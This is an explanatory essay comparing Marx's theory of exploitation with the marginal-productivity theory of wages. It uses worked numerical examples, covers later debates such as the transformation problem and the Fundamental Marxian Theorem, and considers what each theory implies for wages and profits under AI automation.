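# Marx's theory of exploitation and the marginal-productivity theory of wages, and what each predicts for AI automation

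## Two answers to what sets wages

Marx's theory of exploitation and the marginal-productivity theory of wages are rival explanations of how an economy's output is divided between workers and the owners of the machines, land and other resources they use. Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and economist, held that profit comes from the labour workers perform after they have produced value equal to their wages. According to the marginal-productivity theory, a competitive market pays each worker the value of what one more worker would add to output. This theory belongs to neoclassical economics, which began in the 1870s and is still the core of most economics textbooks. Artificial intelligence is a new case for both theories because it can do work that until recently only people could do.

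### One economy, two descriptions

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 machines and a single good. Everyone works eight hours a day, and together they produce 1,000 units a day. Each worker earns 5 units a day, so wages total 500. The machines never wear out and there are no materials to buy, so the other 500 units go to the machines' owners.

Marx would measure the wage in hours of labour. The workers together put in 800 hours, so each unit takes 0.8 hours to produce and a wage of 5 units takes four. A worker produces the equivalent of her wage in half the day and works the other half for the owners without pay. *Capital Volume One* (1867) gives an example with the same proportions. A capitalist spends £410 on materials and machinery and £90 on wages, and gets goods worth £590. Marx set aside the £410, since it only reappears in the price of the product, and compared the £90 of wages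 with the £90 of gain. He concluded that the labourer works "one half of the day for himself, the other half for the capitalist".

In neoclassical theory, the wage equals the output that one more worker would add. If 99 workers on the same 100 machines would make about 995 units, and 101 workers about 1,005, then one worker adds about 5 units, and the wage is 5 units. If one more machine would also add about 5 units, each machine's owner receives 5 units for it. (Output equal to 10 × √(workers × machines) behaves this way.) The 100 workers together receive 500 units and the machine owners receive 500, which adds up to exactly the 1,000 units produced.

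There is no contradiction here because the 500–500 split is only bookkeeping, and each side interprets it using a claim that the books don't contain. Marx claims that machines pass on the value they already have and add none, so he counts the whole net product as the result of 800 hours of labour. The neoclassical economist makes a claim about how output would change if the number of workers or machines changed, and that claim could be false even if every figure in the books stayed the same. If each machine needed exactly one operator, a 101st worker would add nothing and losing one of the 100 would reduce output by 10 units, so the wage of 5 would match neither amount.

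The two descriptions do come apart once something changes. Let better machines double output to 2,000 units with the same people and the same hours. If the doubling is across the board, so that the formula now starts with 20 where it had 10, one more worker adds about 10 units and the competitive wage doubles. On the barest version of Marx's theory the wage depends on what workers need to live by the standards of their time and place. If that is still 5 units, the wage stays at 5, a worker now earns it in two hours, and the owners get the product of the other six. (Marx did not think the standard was fixed for ever, and neoclassical economists know plenty of reasons why a wage might lag. But the starting presumptions really are different.)

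### Terms that cause trouble

A wage is what an employer pays for a period of work, and the real wage is what that payment will buy. The two are the same in the one-good economy, but in a money economy they can move in opposite directions, as the English economist David Ricardo showed in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, when the price of corn rises from £4 to £5 a quarter (an old measure of grain), a labourer's yearly wage rises from £24 to £25, but it buys five quarters instead of six.

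Profit, in the broad sense that matters for the quarrel with Marx, is what the owners of capital keep after paying for labour, materials and wear. Many neoclassical writers use the word more narrowly. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark called the earnings of capital "interest" and kept "profits" for the reward of the entrepreneur who brings labour and capital together. In his terms, the owners' 500 units are interest, and profit is zero because nothing is left over. So a neoclassical economist who says that competition drives profit to zero is not denying that Marx's capitalists have an income. The example gives the amount the owners receive but not the rate of profit, because it doesn't say what a machine costs.

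The labour share is the fraction of output or income that goes to workers, here 50%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, computes it by dividing workers' compensation by output over the same period. Marx's rate of exploitation divides the surplus by wages, so a labour share of 50% corresponds to a rate of 100%. Marx criticised economists for stating the surplus as a fraction of the whole product, because that fraction can never reach 100%. He cited an estimate that the English farm labourer got a quarter of the product and the farmer three quarters, and put the rate of exploitation at 300%.

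National statistics are poorly suited to the conversion because the income that doesn't go to employees is a mixture. According to the Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026), employees' compensation made up 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income in the United States in the second quarter of 2026. The other 49.6 cents include the replacement of worn-out equipment, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, as well as the income of capital.

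A competitive market has many buyers and sellers, none big enough to set the price and all free to deal with somebody else. The example is competitive only if the 100 machines have many separate owners. An owner who offered a wage of 4 would then lose her worker to another owner, who gains from hiring at any wage below 5.

The average product of labour is total output divided by the number of workers, which is 10 units. The marginal product is the extra output from one more worker with the machines held fixed, which is 5. A worker who reasons that she makes ten units because a hundred people make a thousand is using the average product, while an employer deciding whether to let her go will use the marginal product. Both can say in good faith that they are talking about "what she produces", and much of the argument between Marxists and neoclassical economists consists of people using that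 phrase in these two different senses.

### From surplus to margin

The idea that profit is a deduction from what workers make is older than Marx. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith imagined an original state in which nobody had yet appropriated land or accumulated capital, and labourers kept all they produced. Once land is private, the landlord deducts rent from what they produce, and the master who advances their materials and wages then deducts profit. A craftsman who owns his equipment keeps both the wage and the profit, but Smith reckoned that for each such man in Europe, twenty worked under a master. In the example, the craftsman corresponds to a worker who owns her machine and takes home 10 units.

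Smith thought wages depend on a bargain between masters and workmen, whose interests conflict, and that masters usually win it. Masters are few and can combine easily, while the law of his day forbade workmen to do the same. A master could also live for a year or two on his savings, when many workmen could not last a week. Wages have a floor, because if they were too low to raise a family, there would be no next generation of workers. They rise well above it where the demand for labour keeps growing and masters have to bid against each other. Smith used this to explain why a common labourer earned more in New York than in London, although England was much the richer country. He thought wages sank to subsistence when growth stopped, so the usual summary, that the classical economists thought wages equal subsistence, is a little unfair to him.

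Ricardo turned this into a system. Labour has a "natural price", the wage that lets workers live and replace themselves without their numbers growing or shrinking, and the market wage tends towards it. The natural price is more than a biological minimum. Ricardo noted that an English labourer would think himself underpaid if he could afford only potatoes and a mud cabin. Profit is what remains after wages, so it falls when wages rise. In Ricardo's example, a farmer has £720 to divide between himself and ten men. With wheat at £4 a quarter, the men receive £240 and the farmer keeps £480. When a higher wheat price raises their wages to £274 5s., he keeps £445 15s.

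Marx adopted the concepts of the surplus and the customary standard of living, and added a distinction between labour and labour power, the capacity to work, which is what a worker sells. This distinction let him argue that profit arises even when every employer pays the full value of what he buys.

The neoclassical alternative came in two steps, some twenty years apart. In 1871–74 William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras explained prices by the usefulness of one more unit of a good to its buyer, so labour was no longer the source of value. They left the theory of how income is divided mostly unchanged. *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, an online history on the HET Website, traces the new theory of wages to the 1890s and to Ricardo's account of land. Ricardo had pictured farmers putting more and more labour on a fixed amount of land until the last labourer added just his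 own wage. Whatever the others added beyond that went to the landlord as rent. Clark and the English economist John A. Hobson saw that the same reasoning applies to other inputs. If the number of workers is fixed and land or machines are added, each unit of land or machinery earns what the last unit adds. Philip Wicksteed proved in 1894 that such payments use up the product exactly if doubling every input doubles output, as it does in the example's formula.

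Clark was answering the charge that society was "exploiting labor". If the charge were proved, he wrote, "every right-minded man should become a socialist". He argued that free competition "tends to give to labor what labor creates", and that bargaining, which Smith thought had a large role in setting wages, moved pay only "in a local way and within narrow limits".

### Three questions

Clark's answer runs together matters that are better kept apart.

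What determines wages is a causal question that data can help answer. Neoclassical economists say supply and demand set wages. The marginal product of labor determines how many people employers will hire at a given wage, and the wage settles where that number equals the number of people willing to work for it. Marx says wages depend on the customary cost of supporting a worker and her family, and on the balance of power between employers and workers.

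Efficiency alone does not determine the wage of 5 in the example. Economists usually call an outcome efficient if it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make anybody better off without making somebody worse off. The outcome in the example is efficient, provided that everyone is working as they would choose to and no rearrangement would yield more. But a split of 900 units to the owners and 100 to the workers would also be efficient, and so would the reverse, since any transfer from one side to the other leaves somebody with less. If the split changes how much people work or save, the total changes too, and the question becomes harder.

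Clark wrote that whether each person ought to get what he produces is "a matter of pure ethics" and outside his inquiry, but he also called his subject the "honesty" of the social order, and readers took him to mean that paying people what they produce is just. Many of his fellow marginalists disagreed with that view, and Luca Fiorito and Massimiliano Vatiero collect their objections in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"*. Herbert Davenport, for example, remarked in 1908 that a person might agree with Clark's thesis and "be yet the most radical of socialists". Knowing that a machine adds 5 units of output doesn't settle who should own the machine. Likewise, Marx's rate of exploitation is a ratio of hours, and it takes a further argument to show that a rate of 100% measures a wrong.

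### Why AI sharpens the dispute

For most of the history of both theories, machines needed people to run them, so their supporters could argue about who deserved what without doubting that workers were necessary. Ricardo still came to worry about machinery. According to Paul Krugman's *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026), Ricardo dismissed the danger to workers before Parliament in 1819, but in the 1821 edition of his book he declared that replacing human labour with machines is "often very injurious" to labourers. Krugman uses the modern term capital-biased technological change for what Ricardo feared. Such change lowers the demand for labour and raises the demand for capital, and it can push wages down while total output grows.

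Suppose an owner in the example could rent, for 2 units a day, an AI system that does everything a worker does. No competitive employer would then pay a person more than 2, even if a person needs 5 to live. A neoclassical economist could easily explain that wage, but would find it much harder to defend as a fair return for what the worker contributes. If only living labour adds value, as Marx held, it is unclear where owners' profits would come from in a fully automated economy.

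Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that AI will reduce labour's share of income to zero, a claim that Brian Albrecht examines in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). Real wages could still rise as labour's share fell. If output in the example rose to 1,000,000 units and each worker got 500, the labour share would be 5% and the real wage would be a hundred times what it was. Whether wages would rise in this way depends on what sets them.

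In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (2026), the economist Branko Milanovic applied both theories to massive automation. Larry Liu's *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025) had already compared Marx with Ricardo on the same subject, although Milanovic wrote that he knew of nobody who had considered the question from a Marxist perspective. Liu found that Ricardo took lasting technological unemployment more seriously than Marx did. Milanovic added the comparison with neoclassical theory and concluded that, under either theory, capitalism could not survive the automation of everything unless a great deal of income went to people who do not work.

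## Marx's account of wages, surplus value and exploitation

Marx sought to explain how capitalists as a class make a profit in most years even if every commodity sells for exactly what it is worth. Trade on those terms makes nobody richer, and overcharging can't explain the profit because one trader gains only what another loses. Marx concluded that capitalists must be able to buy a commodity that creates more value when used than it costs, and he identified that commodity as labour power.

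### Labour time and labour power

Marx defined the value of a commodity as the labour time socially necessary to produce it, which is the time that workers of average skill and effort need with the equipment normal in their trade. A hand spinner whose competitors use powered machines therefore adds no extra value by taking longer. Marx also remarked that a manufacturer who uses a gold spindle instead of a steel one passes on only the value of a steel spindle to his yarn. If an invention halves the labour time a product requires, units already made lose half their value too. Skilled work counts as a multiple of unskilled work, so a jeweller's day might equal several of a labourer's. In the economy of 100 workers everybody is average, so these complications don't arise and each unit is worth 0.8 hours of labour.

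Throughout the first volume of *Capital*, Marx assumed that goods sell at prices proportional to these values, though he warned in a footnote that even average prices are not related to values this simply.

Economists before Marx had written about the value, or natural price, of labour. Marx thought the phrase made no sense. If value is measured in labour time, the value of twelve hours' labour is twelve hours, which is a tautology. An employer who bought those twelve hours with goods worth twelve hours would also make no profit. If he gave goods worth less, he would break the rule that equal values exchange for each other, and he would do so in the market on which capitalism depends.

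Marx's answer was that workers sell labour power, their capacity to work, rather than labour itself. The buyer gets labour by using that capacity. Marx wrote that the capacity to work differs from work much as the capacity to digest differs from digestion.

Workers offer their labour power for sale only under two conditions. First, they must own it and sell it only for limited periods, since a person who sold it once and for all would be a slave. Second, they must have nothing else to sell, because they lack the tools and materials to make a product themselves. Marx called such a worker free "in the double sense", meaning free to sell her labour power and free of any property that would let her avoid selling it. He insisted that history, not nature, had produced a class of people in this position. In the example, the 100 workers deal with the machines' owners because they have no such property.

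In Marx's account, labour power, like yarn, has value because it takes labour to produce. The capacity to work exists only in a living person, so producing it means keeping that person fit to work the next day. Marx included the food and fuel a worker uses every day, a daily share of longer-lasting goods such as clothes and furniture, the upbringing of the children who will replace today's workers, and the training that a skilled trade requires. In most of his examples, a day's worth of these goods takes six hours of labour to produce and costs three shillings.

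### How an equal exchange leaves a surplus

Marx's main example uses invented figures for a spinner whose labour creates one shilling of value every two hours. A capitalist buys 10 pounds of cotton for 10 shillings, wears out 2 shillings' worth of spindle and pays 3 shillings for a day's labour power. In six hours the spinner turns the cotton into yarn and adds 3 shillings of value. The yarn is worth 15 shillings, which is what it cost to make, so the capitalist makes no profit.

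But the capitalist has bought the use of labour power for a full working day of twelve hours, in which the spinner spins 20 pounds of cotton. The cotton and spindle now cost 24 shillings and the labour power still costs 3, so the capitalist spends 27 shillings. He sells the yarn at its value of 30 shillings.

No one has been cheated, because the capitalist paid the full value of everything he bought and sold the yarn for what it was worth. The surplus exists because a worker can perform twelve hours of labour in a day, while maintaining her for that day takes only six hours of labour, and the amount needed to maintain her doesn't determine how long she can work.

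Marx imagines a capitalist who claims a reward because he abstained from spending his money on himself, supplied the cotton and spindle without which the spinner could have made nothing, and supervised the work. Marx replies that abstinence may be admirable, but if the product is worth only the sum of what went into it, nothing is left to reward abstinence with. He adds that the spinner did the capitalist an equal service by turning the cotton and spindle into yarn. He answers the claim about supervision only with a joke, in which the capitalist's own manager and overseer try to hide their smiles.

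These replies hold only if one already accepts that cotton and spindles add no value of their own. The example can't prove that, but it does show that if labour time governs value, profit does not require fraud or underpayment.

### The three parts of value

Marx divided a capitalist's spending according to what becomes of its value. Money spent on machines, materials and buildings is constant capital, *c*, because its value reappears in the product unchanged. In *Capital* a machine worth £1,000 that lasts 1,000 days passes on £1 a day, however useful it is, while wind or virgin land, which no labour produced, passes on nothing. Money spent on wages is variable capital, *v*, because workers replace it and add a surplus, *s*. So

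value of the product = *c* + *v* + *s*

and the rate of exploitation is *s*/*v*.

The economy of 100 workers has machines that never wear out and uses no materials, so *c* is zero. Half of the 800 hours replace wages, so *v* and *s* are 400 hours each and the rate of exploitation is 100%.

Marx took a more realistic example from the accounts of a cotton mill, which he got from a Manchester spinner. In a week in 1871 the mill used up £378 of cotton, coal, machinery and other inputs, paid £52 in wages and sold its yarn for £510, leaving a surplus of £80. The rate of exploitation was 80/52, or about 154%, so in a ten-hour day the workers spent just under four hours replacing their wages and just over six producing the surplus. The owner would more naturally have divided his £80 by the £430 he had spent and got 19%. Marx accepted this second ratio as a rate of profit (the full capital in the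 mill was larger, since the spindles alone had cost £10,000). But he objected to people treating it as the degree of exploitation, because it made exploitation look small.

The mill's organic composition of capital, *c*/*v*, was 378/52, or a little over 7. Marx wanted this ratio to track changes in how much machinery and material each worker handles, not changes in price alone. He estimated that constant capital made up half the capital in spinning early in the eighteenth century and seven-eighths by his own time. The physical quantity of cotton and equipment used by a given amount of spinning labour had grown many hundreds of times over, but both had become much cheaper to make, so the ratio of values had risen only from 1 to 7. Organic composition affects the rate of profit and how many workers a growing capital employs, but it doesn't enter into *s*/*v*.

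### Longer days and cheaper goods

An owner can get more surplus from the same workers by lengthening their working day. Marx called the result absolute surplus value. If the 100 workers stay for ten hours at the same hourly output and the same daily wage of 5 units, each still replaces her wage in four hours and works the other six for the owners, so the rate of surplus value rises to 150%. Making them work harder has much the same effect because they do more labour in each hour, but Marx defined absolute surplus value only by the longer day.

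In *Value, Price and Profit*, a speech to the International Working Men's Association in June 1865, Marx said that ten hours was the normal English working day until well into the eighteenth century, and that employers stretched it to twelve, fourteen and even eighteen hours during the wars against revolutionary France. He argued that the body sets an elastic limit on the working day, and that as the day lengthens, the wear on a worker grows more than in proportion to the hours. A longer day can therefore leave a worker paid below the value of her labour power even if her daily wage has risen.

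Relative surplus value comes from shortening the part of the working day in which the worker replaces her wage, without lengthening the day itself. This happens when the goods she lives on take less labour to produce. Marx took a twelve-hour day divided into ten hours for the worker and two for the capitalist. If her usual goods come to require a tenth less labour, she replaces her wage in nine hours, the surplus grows to three, and her standard of living stays the same. Cheaper shirts have this effect in proportion to their share of workers' budgets, while cheaper luxuries have no effect. A wage cut could divide the day in the same way. Marx knew such cuts were common, but he set them aside because they push wages below the value of labour power, and he wanted to explain profit without relying on that.

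This can happen without any employer intending to make subsistence cheaper. Suppose a manufacturer's workers each make 12 articles a day, the going price is a shilling an article, and he finds a way for each worker to make 24. He can undercut his competitors by charging tenpence and still raise his daily surplus per worker from one shilling to three. The extra gain disappears once his competitors copy the method. But if workers buy the article, its lower price has by then reduced the value of labour power in every trade, and all employers profit.

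Exploitation is measured in labour hours and living standards in goods, so both can rise at the same time. The table applies this to the 100-worker economy, including the case from the last section in which better machines double output.

| Case | Output per worker (units a day) | Real wage (units a day) | Hours that replace the wage | Hours for the owners | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
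| Original economy | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Ten-hour day, same wage | 12.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| Output doubles, same wage | 20 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 300% |
| Output doubles, wage rises to 8 | 20 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 150% |
| Output doubles, wage doubles | 20 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A worker on 8 units can buy 60% more than she could at the start, and the rate of exploitation has gone up by half. Marx made the same point with an example in money. If productivity doubles and prices halve, a daily wage that falls from 3 shillings to 2s. 6d. still buys two-thirds more. Meanwhile, the employer's surplus grows from 3 shillings to 3s. 6d., and the rate of exploitation rises from 100% to 140%. Marx commented that the gulf between worker and capitalist would keep widening even as the worker consumed more. So a long rise in real wages is no evidence against his account of exploitation, though it does count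 against some of his forecasts.

### What moves wages

The table does not show which row an economy will end up in. The "iron law" that holds wages down to bare subsistence fits badly with what Marx wrote, though many people believe it was his answer. The phrase comes from Ferdinand Lassalle, a rival German socialist.

Marx held that the subsistence that determines the value of labour power contains "a historical and moral element". This is the customary standard of living, an idea he took from Ricardo. He pointed to W. T. Thornton's research, in which farm wages still varied between English districts according to the conditions under which each had come out of serfdom. The physical minimum is lower than the customary standard. A worker who gets only the minimum is paid less than the value of her labour power, because she can't keep it in normal condition.

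How far wages stay above the minimum depends partly on the struggle between workers and employers. Marx's 1865 speech *Value, Price and Profit* was a reply to Weston, a member of the International Working Men's Association who thought that workers gained nothing by pushing up wages. Marx argued that one can state a minimum for wages but not a maximum, and that their level between these limits depends on "the respective powers of the combatants". In a later example, cheaper goods reduce the value of a day's labour power from 4 shillings to 3, but the wage may fall only to 3s. 8d. or to 3s. 2d., depending on the pressure from each side.

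The strength of each side depends in turn on how many workers capital needs. Suppose first that capital grows while technique stays the same. Employers then need more workers every year, and eventually they run short and wages rise. Marx thought wages could keep rising if profits stayed large enough for investment to continue, or could cut into profits so much that investment slowed, employers needed fewer new workers, and wages fell back. In both cases, wages depend on the rate of accumulation. He compared the better-paid worker to someone whose golden chain has been loosened a little.

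But technique usually changes, and the organic composition rises. In Marx's example, a capital grows from £6,000 to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls from half to a fifth, so the capital triples but spending on wages rises only from £3,000 to £3,600. Meanwhile, older firms replace their equipment and dismiss workers. The result is the reserve army, a pool of unemployed and underemployed workers whom employers can hire when trade is good, and whose competition for jobs weakens the position of those who have them.

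*Value, Price and Profit* gives the example of English farm wages, which rose between 1849 and 1859. Farmers responded by introducing machinery, enlarging their farms and converting ploughland to pasture, until there were again more labourers than they needed. In the United States, employers could never build up such a surplus of labourers, because wage workers kept leaving to farm on their own account.

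Marx argued that high wages fall back because they give employers a reason to use fewer workers. Ricardo had attributed the fall to population growth, since better-paid workers would raise more children. Marx's mechanism acts faster, and workers could not stop it by having smaller families.

Some of what Marx said supports the iron-law reading. He closed the speech by saying that capitalist production tends to lower the average standard of wages, and that in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred workers who demand a rise are only defending the existing value of their labour power. He also spoke of wages being pushed towards their minimum limit, which he had defined by physical necessities, so it is hard to defend him by arguing that the value of labour power can fall while the goods it buys increase. His forecast was wrong for the industrial countries, but it concerned the outcome of a struggle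 between workers and capitalists, which he thought free land had already changed in America. An iron law would have made unions useless, whereas Marx told workers that they would sink into a mass of "broken wretches" if they gave up the daily struggle over pay.

### Why unpaid labour looks paid

In the 100-worker economy, the four unpaid hours don't show in the wage. A worker gets 5 units for an eight-hour day, which looks like a price of 0.625 units for every hour. Marx thought that paying labour by a wage makes all of it look paid. He contrasted this with the corvée, under which a peasant worked some days on his own plot and others, unpaid, on his lord's land, so anyone could tell the two apart. He also contrasted it with slavery, where all of a slave's labour looks unpaid, although part of it produces his own keep. Marx traced both the lawyer's picture of a free and equal contract and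 the economist's defence of profit to the appearance that wage labour is fully paid.

Every hour's work goes partly to replace the wage and partly to the surplus, in the same proportion, so the unpaid hours are not a separate part of the working day. Marx sometimes wrote of a first and a second part of the day, but he mocked the economist Nassau Senior for taking that sort of division literally. Senior had argued against shorter factory hours on the ground that manufacturers earned their whole net profit in the last hour. By Marx's calculation, if a mill's working day were cut by an hour, surplus labour would fall from 5¾ hours to 4¾, and the rate of exploitation would still be about 83%.

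Marx uses "exploitation" as a measurement in some passages and as an accusation in others. As a measurement it is the ratio *s*/*v*, which he treats drily. Five hours for the worker and five for the employer give the same rate as six and six, although the second worker performs an hour more of unpaid labour. In the spinner example, he calls the difference between what labour power costs and what it produces a piece of luck for the buyer, but "by no means an injury to the seller". Elsewhere he is openly accusing. He writes that the surplus England invested abroad each year was "embezzled" from the English labourer, who had received no equivalent for it, and that better pay no more ends a wage worker's exploitation than better food ends a slave's.

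The passages are partly consistent. Each purchase of labour power, on its own, is an exchange of equal values. But over the years, capitalists pay wages out of the surplus that workers produced earlier. They are buying labour power with part of the workers' own product, so in one sense capitalists as a class get something for nothing.

Calling this wrong requires a further premise, such as that workers are entitled to what they produce, or that nobody should have power over people who must sell their labour power to live. Marx didn't argue for such a premise in either work, and he had little patience with talk of fair pay. He wanted unions to drop the motto "A fair day's wage for a fair day's work!" and demand the abolition of the wages system.

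## Whether exploitation depends on the labour theory of value

Marx's assumption that prices are proportional to values generally fails in a competitive capitalist economy. His critics concluded that his theory of value is wrong and that his theory of exploitation therefore fails too. His defenders have answered either by repairing the theory of value or by arguing that exploitation never depended on it.

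### Prices and values

Suppose an economy has two sectors, one making materials and the other consumer goods, with all values in hours of labour. The capitalists in each sector spend 100. In materials they spend 80 on constant capital (*c*) and 20 on wages (*v*), and in consumer goods they spend 20 and 80. If the rate of exploitation is 100% in both, the surplus is 20 in materials and 80 in consumer goods, and the products are worth 120 and 180.

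If the products sold at these values, a capitalist would earn 20% by making materials and 80% by making consumer goods. Capital would move into consumer goods until their price had fallen, and the price of materials had risen, far enough to make the two rates equal. So prices can't be proportional to values when sectors combine *c* and *v* in different proportions, unless competition fails to equalise profit rates. (Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover took that way out, arguing that competition creates unequal profit rates as fast as it removes them.)

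Marx's own solution appeared in the third volume of *Capital*, published in 1894, after his death. He argued that workers create surplus value in proportion to their labour, but capitalists share it in proportion to the capital they have advanced. In this example, a total surplus of 100 on a total capital of 200 gives both sectors a profit rate of 50%, and each sector's product sells for 150, which Marx called its "price of production". Capitalists in materials get 30 more than the value of their product, and those in consumer goods get 30 less. Total price still equals total value, at 300, and total profit still equals total surplus value, at 100.

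The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk objected in 1896 that this abandoned the original theory, in which labour time was supposed to explain the ratios at which goods exchange. A statement about the sum of all prices does not explain those ratios. Foley and Duménil (2008), in *Marxian transformation problem*, reply that Marx only needed to show that exploitation is consistent with competition. That is a fair reading of Marx's purpose, but it makes the argument depend on the two totals.

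Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, an economist and statistician, challenged the totals a decade later. Marx had given the products new prices but left the capitalists' costs at the old values, even though capitalists buy materials from one another at the new prices. Marx acknowledged that there was "always the possibility of an error" in treating costs this way, but he did not pursue the problem.

To correct the error, suppose that workers keep buying the same goods. Let *x* be the price of materials that took one hour to make, *y* the price of consumer goods that took one hour, and *r* the rate of profit. Then

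120*x* = (1 + *r*)(80*x* + 20*y*)

180*y* = (1 + *r*)(20*x* + 80*y*)

In the solution, *x* is about 2.58 times *y* and the profit rate is about 37%. If prices are scaled so that total price is 300, as in the table, total profit is only 81.

| | *c* | *v* | *s* | Value | Marx's price | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 150 | 190 |
| Consumer goods | 20 | 80 | 80 | 180 | 150 | 110 |
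| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total profit | | | | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Rate of profit | | | | unequal | 50% | 37% |

A higher price level would bring total profit up to 100, but total price would then be 372, so no price level preserves both totals. If the sector with the large wage bill makes the materials instead, the same figures for *c*, *v* and *s* give a profit rate of 46%. Marx's table therefore doesn't contain enough information to fix the rate of profit. The equations can fix it, but they need only the physical inputs, the hours of work and the goods workers buy. Paul Samuelson, the American economist, joked in 1971 that one transforms values into prices by writing down the values, rubbing them out and writing down the prices.

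### Two attempts at repair

Mohun and Veneziani (2017), in *Value, Price and Exploitation*, treat the transformation problem as an impossibility result. Values cannot be independent of prices while profit rates are equal and both of Marx's totals hold. Anyone who wants to keep the theory has to give up or redefine at least one of these conditions.

Gérard Duménil and Duncan Foley independently proposed the New Interpretation in the late 1970s. They compare total price with total value only for the net product, what remains after replacing the materials used up. They also treat the wage as a sum of money that gives workers a claim on part of the year's labour, rather than as a fixed basket of goods. In their example, 250 billion hours of work produce a net product worth $10 trillion, so an hour of labour corresponds to $40. A worker earning $24 an hour would therefore be paid for 36 minutes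 of each hour worked.

In the two-sector economy, 200 hours of new labour produce a net product priced at 200. If wages are 100, profit is also 100, so the rate of exploitation is 100% at any set of prices. For both sectors to earn the same profit rate, materials must now be priced at 240 and consumer goods at 160, which makes total price 400 while total value is 300. The workers can also spend their wages of 100 on consumer goods that took 112.5 hours to make, although only 100 of the workers' hours count as paid under the theory. The rate of exploitation has become the ratio of profits to wages, which economists can calculate without a theory of value. Mohun and Veneziani reply that the ratio follows from deeper assumptions about how labour creates value, but anyone who doubts that only labour creates value will doubt those assumptions too.

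Supporters of the temporal single-system reading, such as Andrew Kliman and Alan Freeman, deny that Marx made an error. Capitalists buy their materials before anyone knows what this year's output will sell for, so a price of 150 affects next year's costs, not this year's. If a product's value is the money its maker paid for inputs, converted into labour hours, plus the new labour, both totals hold in every period.

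This reading is hard to reconcile with Marx's own view, quoted by Foley and Duménil, that a thing's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it now. It also makes values depend on past market prices, and Mohun and Veneziani object that it leaves those prices unexplained. Kim (2010), in *The Recent Controversy on Marx's Value Theory*, finds both repairs circular, because each gets its exchange rate between labour hours and money from the transformation that the rate is meant to support.

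### Profit and surplus labour

In 1963 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio set aside the totals and asked only whether profit and surplus labour always occur together. Let *b* be the goods a worker buys with a day's wage, and λ*b* the labour needed to produce them, as a fraction of a day. The rate of profit is positive if and only if λ*b* is less than 1. Michio Morishima later developed this result, now known as the Fundamental Marxian Theorem.

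If profit were zero, the price of every good would consist entirely of wages, including the wages of the people who made its inputs. A day's wage would then buy goods that took exactly a day to make. Any positive rate of profit raises all prices relative to the wage, so a day's wage buys goods that took less than a day to make. This argument does not require prices to be proportional to values. In the corrected example, the rate of exploitation is 100% and the rate of profit is 37%, but the theorem concerns only the fact that both are above zero.

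When workers always buy the same basket, the rate of profit and the rate of exploitation also rise and fall together. Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Exploitation, class income and welfare in a Sraffian economy with consumption preferences*, shows that this stops being true once people choose what to buy. (Piero Sraffa was the Italian economist whose 1960 book calculated prices directly from technique and the division of income.) In the paper's two-good example, a higher profit rate makes the good that embodies more labour relatively cheaper, and workers switch to it. Raising the profit rate from 50% to 60% cuts the rate of exploitation from about 129% to about 56%, and total profit falls from 81% of wages to 57%. The example assumes that workers treat the two goods as nearly interchangeable, and the usual result returns if both classes consume the goods in fixed proportions. The theorem itself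 survives, since neither rate reaches zero, but the rate of profit is an unreliable guide to how much surplus labour workers perform.

Joint production, in which one process yields several goods, is a more serious problem. Yoshihara (2016), in *A Progress Report on Marxian Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a day's work with the better technique yields two units of one good and one unit of another. A worker consumes one unit of each per day, so the capitalist keeps the spare unit of the first good and makes a profit if it sells. But a unit of the second good takes a full day to produce by any method, so the worker's consumption cannot be produced in less than a day. By Morishima's measure, there is therefore no surplus labour, even though the capitalist makes a profit. Yoshihara blames the measure, since it would be odd if exploitation depended on a technical fact about by-products.

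### Exploited corn

In the early 1980s Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, John Roemer, and Samuelson raised a more awkward point. Suppose that growing one unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and a day's labour, and that a day's labour earns a quarter of a unit. A unit of corn then embodies two days of labour, one in the field and one in the seed. The day's wage therefore embodies half a day of labour, the worker performs the other half day unpaid, and the rate of exploitation is 100%.

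Value can also be measured in corn instead of labour. Growing one unit of corn uses up half a unit as seed and a quarter as the worker's food, so one unit embodies only 0.75 units of corn, and a quarter is left over. Corn is then exploited by the same standard as labour, because it yields more corn than is used up in growing it, just as labour power yields more labour than is needed to produce it.

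The generalised commodity exploitation theorem extends this to any basic commodity, meaning one that every line of production needs directly or indirectly. Profit is positive exactly when steel, or electricity, is "exploited" in this sense. So Okishio's theorem is correct but can't show that labour is the special source of profit. It shows that profit requires an economy to produce more than it uses up, including what its workers consume.

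Some Marxists answer that the figures for labour differ in kind from those for seed. How much work a day's wage buys depends on discipline, resistance and bargaining, as *Labour Subsumption and Exploitation*, a chapter of Ernesto Screpanti's book on Marx, describes, whereas seed corn doesn't respond to supervision. Yoshihara accepts this but denies that it justifies the measure, which would give the same number however the figures came about. In *Labour and Value*, Screpanti gives up the labour theory of value but still measures exploitation in hours, because they express it from the worker's side. That is a good reason to count in hours, though it rests on an interest in workers rather than on the arithmetic.

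### Cohen and Nozick

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the labour theory of value had never supported the charge of exploitation. Cohen (1983) points out in *More on Exploitation and the Labour Theory of Value* that Marx defines value by the labour now needed to make a thing, which implies nothing about who made it. Even if labour did create value, that would not support the charge either. If people's desire for a good created its value, nobody would think the seller exploited them by charging for it.

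Cohen based the charge of exploitation on the claim that workers create the product, the thing that has value. The capitalist exploits them, he argued, by receiving part of the value of what they create. Cohen called this the Plain Argument and thought it had always been what motivated Marxists. He quoted a union song that expresses the argument without mentioning value. In it, the people who ploughed the prairies and dug the mines stand starving among the wonders they have made.

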